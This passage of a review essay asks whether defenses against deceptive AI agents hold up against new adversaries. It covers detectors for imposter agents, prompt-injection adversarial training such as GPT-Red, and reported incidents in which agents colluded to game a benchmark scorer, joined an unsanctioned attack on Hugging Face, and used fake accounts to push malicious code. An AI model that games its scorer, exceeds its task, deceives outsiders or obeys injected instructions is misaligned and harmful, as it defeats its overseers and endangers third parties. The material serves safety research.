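where $\alpha$ is the size of the correction. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the errors of the uncorrected detector. ANIL minimizes the errors that remain after the correction, which favors features that let a few examples make a large difference.

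When a new tactic appears after deployment, the detector needs only step 2, which takes seconds. Across the 62 test strategies, this correction raised the meta-trained detector's average F1 from 0.547 to 0.740, a gain of 0.193, compared with only 0.025 for an ordinarily fine-tuned detector. The meta-trained detector had scored below 0.2 on 17 fourth-generation strategies, and its score rose to between 0.33 and 0.74 on 15 of them. Despite these large improvements, many of the corrected detectors would still miss a lot of imposters or raise many false alarms.

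The gain also depends on how common imposters are. The test had five honest examples for every imposter. With 75, the correction lowered the average F1 by 0.134. Recall still rose from 0.48 to 0.69, but precision fell from 0.82 to 0.36 because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most agents are honest. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend resetting the alarm threshold after each correction, but the standard formula they tried overcorrected, and recall fell to 0.30.

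Getting the ten imposter examples is a harder problem. The researchers suggest that a person could review the messages the detector flags, which works if the detector already catches the tactic some of the time. If it never does, the team has to discover the deception some other way, such as by investigating a lost game. Rapid retraining is therefore most useful after an attack has already done damage, and it offers little protection when a saboteur needs to betray the team only once.

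### Informing the team or removing the suspect

For the live games in the first table, Le Mercier and colleagues used the meta-trained detector without any correction for new tactics. They had trained it only on the first two generations, and it faced 20 of the most damaging strategies from the last two.

In one set of games, every agent saw the detector's estimate for each teammate before voting. The detector flagged the imposter on only 34% of the imposter's turns. When it did, the team followed the imposter's bad advice 4% of the time, compared with 20% when it didn't. This was enough to raise the median result from −284.5 to +30.5.

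But the reports confused honest teams. When a report gave a teammate a 0% chance of being an imposter, some agents concluded that the teammate must be good at chess. Others took the number as a rating of the teammate's move, or reasoned that if everyone else was innocent, they must be the imposter themselves. In games with no imposter, 22 of the 26 agents who had correctly disagreed with the majority gave in after seeing the report, compared with 8 of 26 without a report.

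Silently removing a flagged agent for the rest of the game worked much better. The team finished 262 centipawns ahead, which the researchers consider practically equivalent to the honest team's lead of 198. The detector removed the imposter in 89% of games, after an average of seven team decisions, and removed only one honest agent across all the games.

A detector that misses two thirds of an imposter's messages can still work this way because it gets many chances. If it had an independent 34% chance of catching the imposter on each turn, its chance of at least one success in $k$ turns would be

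$$1 - 0.66^k$$

which is 71% after three turns and 94% after seven. On those assumptions, though, the first success should come after about three turns on average. It actually took about seven, which suggests that some imposters were much harder to catch than others, as the scores for individual strategies also indicate.

Permanent removal helps only if the same agent remains the imposter, as it did in these games. In most of the other games, a randomly chosen agent played the imposter on each turn. But the imposter's fixed identity doesn't explain the whole improvement. When the imposter stayed the same and the agents saw a running record of the detector's suspicions, the team finished only 46.5 centipawns ahead. Wolf and colleagues also found that their aggregator did better when they discarded the suspicious answer than when they only labeled it.

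These games were a held-out test because the search never trained the imposters against the detector that removed them. It had tuned them to evade simpler detectors, mainly ones based on wording. The team told the remaining agents nothing about a removal, so an imposter could learn little from one game, but over many games it could still learn which behavior got it removed. Le Mercier and colleagues have also published the detector, so an attacker could practice against a private copy, as attackers did with KataGo. Their experiments didn't include such an attacker.

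All the main results come from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one task, with teams of four that included at most one imposter. The researchers chose this model because it was by far the best chess player of the eight model configurations they tried. They expect the same kinds of failure in other teams of identical agents but don't claim that the numbers would be the same.

### Does suspicion generalize better than learned patterns?

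A detector trained on past imposters relies on features that a new imposter can avoid. An agent that is wary of its teammates can instead consider whether a claim is true and who benefits if others believe it. Both questions still apply when the deceiver changes its wording.

Le Mercier and colleagues have some evidence that general judgment transfers well. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro one imposter message from each of the 240 strategies, along with messages from 720 honest agents. With five labeled examples in its instructions, Gemini caught 239 of the 240 imposters (99.6%). The examples all came from the first two generations of strategies, but Gemini still caught at least 61 of the 62 later ones. The meta-trained detector caught 87% in the same test, even though it had trained on 178 of the 240 strategies.

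Gemini's weakness was false alarms. It flagged 7.8% of honest agents with five examples and 6.4% with ten, while the meta-trained detector flagged none. In a 20-turn game with three honest agents, a detector has 60 chances to make a false accusation. If a single accusation led to removal and the errors were independent, a 6.4% error rate would remove at least one honest agent in 98% of games. Requiring several accusations before removal might let a team use Gemini's better coverage, but the researchers didn't test this.

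General judgment also depends on how the question is asked. In another test, Gemini had no examples and caught only 39% of imposters, all of them from the first two generations or earlier. It often reasoned that an agent arguing for a decent move must be honest because an imposter would recommend a bad one, but the imposters were deliberately avoiding the worst moves.

Nöther and colleagues' results count against relying on warnings. They told agents to watch for adversaries and refuse harmful actions. The effect on the overall attack success rate ranged from a 5.5% reduction to a 22% increase, depending on the model. The chess agents may have benefited more because they could check an imposter's claims by analyzing the board themselves. An agent arranging travel may have no independent way to check a colleague's plausible request. Suspicion probably generalizes best where agents can verify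 what they hear, and it can do more harm than good where they can't.

### Persuasion that no person would try

Suspicion can still fail if a tactic doesn't look like manipulation. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, May 2026) describes tests in which two language-model agents, a buyer and a seller, bargained over coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, counted how often the seller accepted less than $4, which was worse for the seller than making no deal.

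When two copies of GPT-5 negotiated 1,000 times without special instructions, neither copy ever took a loss. The researchers then used about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them unrelated to negotiation, to generate about 30,000 bargaining tactics for the buyer. One tactic cited a made-up international treaty that limited the price of coffee.

With these tactics, the seller took a loss in 0.2% of negotiations when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% when it was GPT-5 and 17.1% when it was Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The researchers report that the models resisted familiar pressure, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, and sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning. They argue that the models engaged with the story instead of dismissing it because training data contains many examples of ordinary bargaining tricks but few of these strange ones.

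This explanation is plausible but untested. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how unusual each tactic was compared with the training data or report a separate loss rate for familiar tactics. The two stronger models also resisted the odd tactics more than 99% of the time, but an attacker that can make thousands of attempts needs only a few successes. In an earlier Microsoft test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The coffee tactics instead relied on arguments, much as a deceptive teammate would.

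### Reading the model instead of its messages

A deceiver can change its wording more easily than the computation that produces that wording. A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes.

Probes have transferred well between some kinds of lying. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple cases, such as a model following instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on a test. The probes ranked a randomly chosen deceptive response above an honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time, but the researchers still considered them too weak to be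 a robust defense.

Hidden-role games involve other agents and longer deceptions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play *Among Us*, a game in which impostors secretly kill crew members and lie about it in group discussions. Probes trained on a model that was only pretending to be dishonest ranked deceptive statements in the game above honest ones more than 95% of the time. The models themselves were less reliable at detecting deception, and those trained with reinforcement learning tended to be much better at deceiving than at detecting it.

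The impostors' instructions in this game state their role. A probe might partly detect that a model is playing a deceiver, which would help less with an agent that had no such instructions but whose training had gone wrong. Probes also need access to the suspect's activations, which a team usually won't have when another organization runs the agent. Both studies tested probes on new situations, whereas a fresh-adversary test would train a model to deceive its teammates while keeping the probe's score low.

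## Does adversarial training of frontier language models hold against unseen attacks?

Adversarial training has made OpenAI's models much harder to hijack, even with attacks and in settings excluded from training. The gains have been smaller and less consistent against attacks written by outsiders.

A *prompt injection* is an instruction placed in something a language model reads, such as an email or a web page, to override what the user asked. Hostile instructions in a message from another agent are also prompt injections, because an agent has to read its teammates' messages but shouldn't obey whatever they contain. A deceptive teammate can also do harm just by passing on false information, so resisting prompt injections is only part of resisting deception.

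Defenses have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injections and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to give help it has learned to refuse. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

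### Training an attacker and its targets together

OpenAI responded by training against an attacker that keeps learning. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and uses only internally. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

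GPT-Red can alter only what a realistic attacker might control, such as one search result or a few unprotected files. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Pick a task, a defender model, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a harmful goal such as leaking private data.
2. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, see how it reacts and revise them before submitting a final version.
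3. Check that the attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from there.
5. Score both models and update both with reinforcement learning.

In simplified form, the rewards for an attack hidden in outside content are

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = v\,h, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = (1 - h)\,c$$

where $v$ is 1 if the attack is valid, $h$ is 1 if it achieves its harmful goal, and $c$ is 1 if the defender completes the user's task. Each is otherwise 0. A defender that refuses to do anything is safe from the attacker but earns nothing, so it can't succeed by being suspicious of everything. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter summary of the project, reports that the training left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected.

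These rewards aren't zero-sum, because both models get no reward if the attack fails and the defender also fails its task. The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games therefore wouldn't apply to this training even if it worked perfectly.

Wallace and colleagues studied the loop in smaller experiments with *direct* injections, in which a user tries to override instructions from the system's developer. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, so there was little sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies without improving, as can happen in self-play. On held-out tests, defenders trained this way were more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker model, even one that could revise its attacks.

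### Narrow attackers make poor training partners

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, each resistant to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to target each one's weaknesses. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one didn't always work on the others.

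Here, a population of defenders leads the attacker to produce more varied attacks, which are then used to train the next model. The population in Laser Tag instead consisted of opponents, and it made the defended agent harder to beat.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that this variety matters more than the number of attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack programs against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

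The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both with three attacks that neither had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its worst result was 19 hijacked tasks out of 40, compared with 11 for the other copy.

A difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition, since both programs tended to reuse a successful trick in new words. Both programs checked for variety, but the checks measured differences in wording. The two collections also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate variety as the cause.

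### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

After training GPT-Red on models up to GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues then measured how often GPT-5.6 resisted attacks of three kinds that they had kept out of its training:

- *Stronger attacks.* They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each one worked on a defender model. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half and faced the stronger half in the test.
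- *New datasets.* They held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, with its own tasks and scenarios.
- *A new domain.* They left out agentic coding altogether, meaning software work in which the model uses tools to read and change files.

By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test set. Labeling and grading errors made a perfect score impossible on some tests, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

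In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onward in scenarios from a 2025 public contest that neither GPT-Red nor the target models had trained on. GPT-Red could test attacks on each model and revise them. Its average success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

This result isn't directly comparable to the much lower 50% to 89% resistance on the held-out sets. Those sets concentrated on attacks that had already proved strong, while the exercise counted all of GPT-Red's attempts, including those that failed against every target.

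GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people for the same contest. The grader marked one attack as successful, but a human check found that this was a mistake. Gray Swan, the security firm behind the contest, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

GPT-Red's low success rate is more meaningful because it is a strong attacker. Against the older GPT-5.1, it found working attacks in 84% of the contest's scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants, according to OpenAI. After practicing on a simulation, it also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its harmful goals. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

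### How new were the attacks?

GPT-Red had already encountered much of what was new to GPT-5.6 in these tests. It generated both the stronger and weaker halves of the attacks, so the stronger ones may have been harder versions of familiar tricks. GPT-5.6's adversarial training did not include agentic coding, but GPT-Red had trained in that setting. The tests show that GPT-5.6 can apply what it learned from GPT-Red in new settings, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker that uses different strategies.

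The human attacks come from different attackers, but people wrote them for the models of late 2025, and OpenAI replayed them against GPT-5.6. Nobody could see GPT-5.6's responses and try again. KataGo's patched networks also passed a test of replayed attacks.

The contest exercise is more demanding because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, but it searched for those attacks using skills learned on other models. The paper doesn't report a fresh-adversary test, in which OpenAI would continue training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and see whether GPT-Red's success rate recovered.

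OpenAI had trained the previous model, GPT-5.5, on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. GPT-Red then trained with GPT-5.5 among its targets and found working attacks against it. This is close to a fresh-adversary test, and GPT-5.5 failed it, so the newer model could fail too. Wallace and colleagues seem to expect this to happen again, since they plan to use each more robust model to train a stronger attacker. They write that robustness "remains far from solved".

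The steady decline in GPT-Red's success rate is encouraging but ambiguous for a similar reason. Each new model had trained on attacks from a more advanced relative of GPT-Red, so the models may have become more robust in general or only better prepared for this line of attackers.

Still, the held-out conditions for GPT-5.6 are unusually broad. It faced new tasks and a new domain, whereas the robot and StarCraft defenses faced new adversaries in the same game. If it had only memorized attacks, it should have failed badly on most of these tests. The most modest plausible interpretation is that it learned a fairly general tendency to ignore instructions in outside content, with gaps that GPT-Red doesn't often find.

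### Attacks from outside OpenAI

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that several companies use. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives its results for models available in July 2026. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 variants, and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5. This benchmark therefore shows almost no improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, although OpenAI's own tests showed a clear gain.

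The order of the three variants also reversed. The middle column below gives the average success rate per attempt in OpenAI's tests of *indirect* injections, which are hidden in outside content, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The last column gives Schneier's figures for success within 15 attempts.

| Model | OpenAI's tests, per attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
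|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The gap between 3.77% and 20.0% for Sol is mostly due to the number of attempts. A single attempt in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to OpenAI's figure. It is harder to explain why the variants' order reversed, with Luna the most robust against OpenAI's attacks and by far the least robust against Gray Swan's. A good score against GPT-Red evidently doesn't predict a good score against other attackers, though the differences in OpenAI's column are small and may not be meaningful on their own.

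Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did far better on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic also measured no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. These results show that a much lower rate is possible, but because they compare finished products rather than training methods, they can't establish whether Anthropic's training generalizes better or included attacks more like Gray Swan's.

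### What persistence adds

If every attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

$$1 - 0.969^{15} \approx 38\%$$

The measured 20.0% is much lower, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain scenarios. An attacker who can choose the scenario would therefore succeed more often than average, while one limited to a well-protected scenario might never succeed.

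Repeated attempts made attacks on earlier Claude models more likely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Success also depended on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the later Opus 4.6 never succeeded within 200 attempts in a coding environment, but succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

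Results like these make a held-out domain a valuable test, because robustness in one setting is weak evidence of robustness in another. They also suggest that coding, the domain OpenAI held out, may be one of the easier domains to protect.

The researchers who compared PISmith and RL-Hammer tested their own defense, PIPETTE, against persistent attackers. PIPETTE sorts attacks by technique and gives the attack program extra reward for finding a new technique. It then trains the defended agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way.

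Attackers that rewrote their prompt injections over about 250 attempts succeeded against the defended Qwen3-4B on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which were chosen because an unprotected model had failed them. The defended model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% compared with 61.86%. The defense may have held up fairly well because checking whether an action serves the user doesn't require recognizing an attack, but 40 tasks are too few to be confident.

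### GPT-6 and messages from other agents

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79%, or about 18 times fewer successful attacks. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

This time, resistance to outside attacks clearly improved too. Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in early 2026. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Sol's figure differs from the 20.0% above, probably because the benchmark used a different selection of attacks.

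The improvement of about threefold is much smaller than the 18-fold one, although the two tests measure success differently. Astra also ran with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all of its improvement. People had written these attacks by April, so they couldn't have adapted them to Astra.

The Sol model resisted every human attack from the 2025 contest but was vulnerable to 2026 attacks in more than a quarter of scenarios. The newer benchmark also covers coding and computer use, so the age of the attacks isn't the only difference. Still, replaying the 2025 attacks overstated the model's robustness.

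OpenAI changed its jailbreak tests for Astra, which addresses part of the criticism of the GPT-5.6 results. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. Other held-out attackers could converse with the model and adapt, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models against both. This is better evidence of generalization than a test with GPT-Red's own attacks, though it concerns harmful requests from users rather than messages from other agents.

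Astra's robustness doesn't automatically extend to related models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, from the same family, also scored 99.99% against direct injections but only 97.13% against indirect ones, a failure rate about 14 times Astra's. If a team combined the two models, an attacker could target Sol as the weaker member.

That weaker member could then pass the attack to other agents. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw this only in simulations and plans to train future models against it. Such an attack would turn loyal agents into hostile teammates without changing their policies, much as false observations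 did to the StarCraft Stalker.

OpenAI has tested how models respond to messages from other agents. In one experiment, an agent with a browsing task had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board, which contained instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

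Sol had trained against GPT-Red and resisted more than 96% of indirect injections in OpenAI's tests, but that robustness didn't carry over to this experiment, where it failed 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the experiment to provoke this behavior, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. If OpenAI based those revisions on Sol's responses, the comparison also favors Astra, and a fair test would need revisions based on Astra's responses too.

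## What does this imply for defending against misaligned AI agents?

A *misaligned* AI agent pursues something its developers didn't intend. Researchers built the saboteurs in the earlier experiments on purpose, whereas a misaligned agent would get its aims by accident, through flawed training. The results from games suggest a short argument that such an agent would be hard to defend against:

1. Defenses produced by training fail against adversaries that adapt to them.
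2. A capable misaligned agent could adapt to the defenses it faces.
3. Therefore, trained defenses alone will not hold against such an agent.

The premises don't support a conclusion this strong. If an agent could adapt, the defenses might fail, but the agent would also need a reason to work against them and enough information to find a weakness.

### Do defenses fail whenever the adversary adapts?

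New attackers beat every defended Go program that Tseng and colleagues tested, and adapted attacks got past most of the 12 language-model defenses that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined. There is less evidence about the StarCraft and chess teams, which most resemble a group of AI agents with a traitor among them. Nobody has clearly shown how well those teams withstand an adversary trained against the finished defense, so the first premise is an extrapolation in their case.

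A defense that eventually fails may still increase the resources an attack requires, as training against many opponents did in Laser Tag. The experiments support the weaker premise that an adaptive adversary usually finds a weakness if it has the resources to keep looking. Whether a misaligned agent would have those resources is a separate question.

### How many tries would it get?

Attackers in the games practiced under conditions that a misaligned agent is unlikely to have. Gleave and colleagues' attackers could keep practicing against a robot that didn't remember earlier games, and they could lose without consequences. An agent working inside a company might get only a few chances at a serious betrayal, and its developers could shut it down or retrain it after a failed attempt.

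Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. An agent that tries once will almost certainly fail, but one that tries 1,200 times has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose the developers have a 1% chance of noticing each failure and put a stop to all further attempts once they notice one. Even with no other limit on the number of tries, the chance of ever succeeding is

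$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because an attacker can learn from its failures. A language-model agent may also need less practice than a game-playing program, because it can read and reason about a defense, much as a human expert learned to beat KataGo by studying the attacker's games. It may also learn from the experience of other copies of itself. And if it can tell when it is being tested, it can behave well until a real opportunity comes, so its developers never see the failures they would need to train against.

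Two incidents from July 2026 give some evidence on whether current agents do these things.

### The agents that studied their scorer

In the first incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. By the benchmark's estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store.

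METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

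Most of the agents aimed to learn how the benchmark was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. An agent working alone can't observe its scoring, because its run ends when it submits an answer. To get around this, some agents that had nearly used up their budgets arranged for information to reach the others after their own submissions. One such attempt revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

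Agents also took risks for the group that made no sense for their own tasks. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others. METR thinks even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone.

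This weakens the objection that a misaligned agent gets few tries. Even if each agent gets only a few, a thousand copies that share their results get many in total, and what they learn can remain available after any one copy is gone.

But the agents' reasoning about the defense was wrong. OpenAI had never implemented the check they feared, so an agent could have received full marks just by submitting the flag it had generated. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the nonexistent check, and they had found no general way to do so by July 13, when the period under investigation ended. An attacker that saw its score after every attempt, as the game attackers did, would have discovered the mistake at once. Reasoning can replace practice only if the agent understands the defense correctly, and copies of one model may all misunderstand it in the same way.

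### When most of the team joins in

The Hugging Face attack also casts doubt on an assumption behind most of the team defenses, that most teammates are loyal. The chess experiments had at most one imposter in a team of four, and the StarCraft experiments usually had one saboteur. Carminati and colleagues' cryptographic protocols need a loyal majority.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

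Wolf and colleagues' filter, which discards the answer that differs from the rest, would have discarded the answer of the agent that refused. Copies of the same model respond to the same temptation in similar ways, so a team of copies may contain no saboteurs or consist almost entirely of them. Experiments with a single planted saboteur can't show how well a defense would work when nearly every agent is a saboteur.

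The agents in the incident mostly cooperated with each other and aimed their deception outside the group, so the incident doesn't test any defense against deceptive teammates. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, the purpose was always to trick the automated scorer, and agents rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people.

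These findings are also less certain than the precise numbers make them seem. The investigators couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

### Attacking people it called simulated

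The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. From July 25 to 28, agents worked on two hacking challenges with open internet access. AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of them came from 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5, which ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

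In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI had not asked for anything like this, and it reports that no harm resulted. The fake accounts fit the definition of a deceptive strategy well. A maintainer who sees several accounts asking for the same change may believe that several people want it, and may reasonably accept it for that reason.

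It was unclear at first whether the model knew that the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by running the model in simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly.

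Agents do sometimes behave well when they suspect a test, and OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But Mythos 5 used the supposed test as an excuse to behave badly. If the model had sincerely believed that nobody was real, its attacks would be weaker evidence of how it treats actual people. Correcting the belief made no difference, however, so the belief probably didn't cause the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

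Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement. The newer models should also be safer in real use if training explains it, but they may be no safer than Mythos 5 if test awareness does.

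Together, the two incidents show that current agents will act against their developers' wishes, deceive outsiders and pool what they learn, at least in hacking tests with some safeguards switched off. That makes the second premise plausible. But neither incident involved an agent learning to get past a defense that had been trained to stop it, so they don't establish how successfully such agents would adapt.

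### How much the games prove

Tseng and colleagues take the failures in Go as a sign that robustness will be hard to achieve elsewhere, because Go should favor the defender. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) also treats attacks from games as relevant. It cites Gleave and colleagues' work as an example of how agents might deceive each other's decision processes, and warns that such threats will grow as AI agents interact across the internet.

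But Schroeder de Witt also cautions that research on how agents learn together only partly shows how systems of pre-trained AI agents will respond to each other, and that it is still debated whether attackers or defenders have the overall advantage. Language-model agents start with broad knowledge, which could help an attacker think of a trick without millions of practice games, but could also help a defender recognize one. A KataGo network could draw only on its training games, whereas a chess agent given five labeled examples recognized almost every imposter it was shown.

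People also disagree about what kind of adversary the recent incidents involve. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Bronson Schoen, who studies deceptive behavior in AI models at Apollo Research, doubts that today's incidents come from models with coherent long-term plans. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen argues that current models mostly seek reward or try to satisfy whatever is grading them.

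The evidence from METR fits Schoen's view fairly well. The agents focused on a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. An agent like that adapts to whatever determines its score and has no reason to attack other defenses unless they get in its way. A saboteur trying to make its team fail would look for weaknesses anywhere. But Schoen adds that a model with a real long-term aim could behave exactly like one that is only gaming a test, so it is only weakly reassuring that the agents didn't obviously plot.

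The games show that trained agents often have weaknesses that ordinary testing misses, even when they perform well. They provide almost no evidence about whether a misaligned agent will look for those weaknesses, because the experimenters gave the adversaries their goal.

### Training the potential saboteur instead

If the motive is the uncertain part, developers could train agents not to want to deceive anyone, which would make the weaknesses of their teammates matter less. This approach also depends on generalization, because good behavior learned in some situations has to carry over to temptations that the training didn't include.

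In 2025, Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested this for *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they taught models written principles against covert actions, such as hiding a relevant fact from the user or deliberately doing badly on a test. They also trained the models to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

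This is a large improvement under conditions much like a held-out test. But at a rate of 0.4%, a widely used model would still act covertly in 4,000 of every million tasks. The evaluations deliberately provoked such behavior, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. More worryingly, the researchers found that o3 acted covertly less often when it was aware of being evaluated, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

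A later OpenAI experiment, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), looked at a wider range of behavior. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of these conversations into otherwise standard reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training without them. The model trained with them did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered behavior including deception, cheating on tasks and harmful advice.

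In two variations of the experiment, the effect extended beyond the subjects used in training. A model trained on these traits only in conversations about health also improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health. Another model, whose trait training left out health and science, still improved on health evaluations. This resembles the reverse of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many others.

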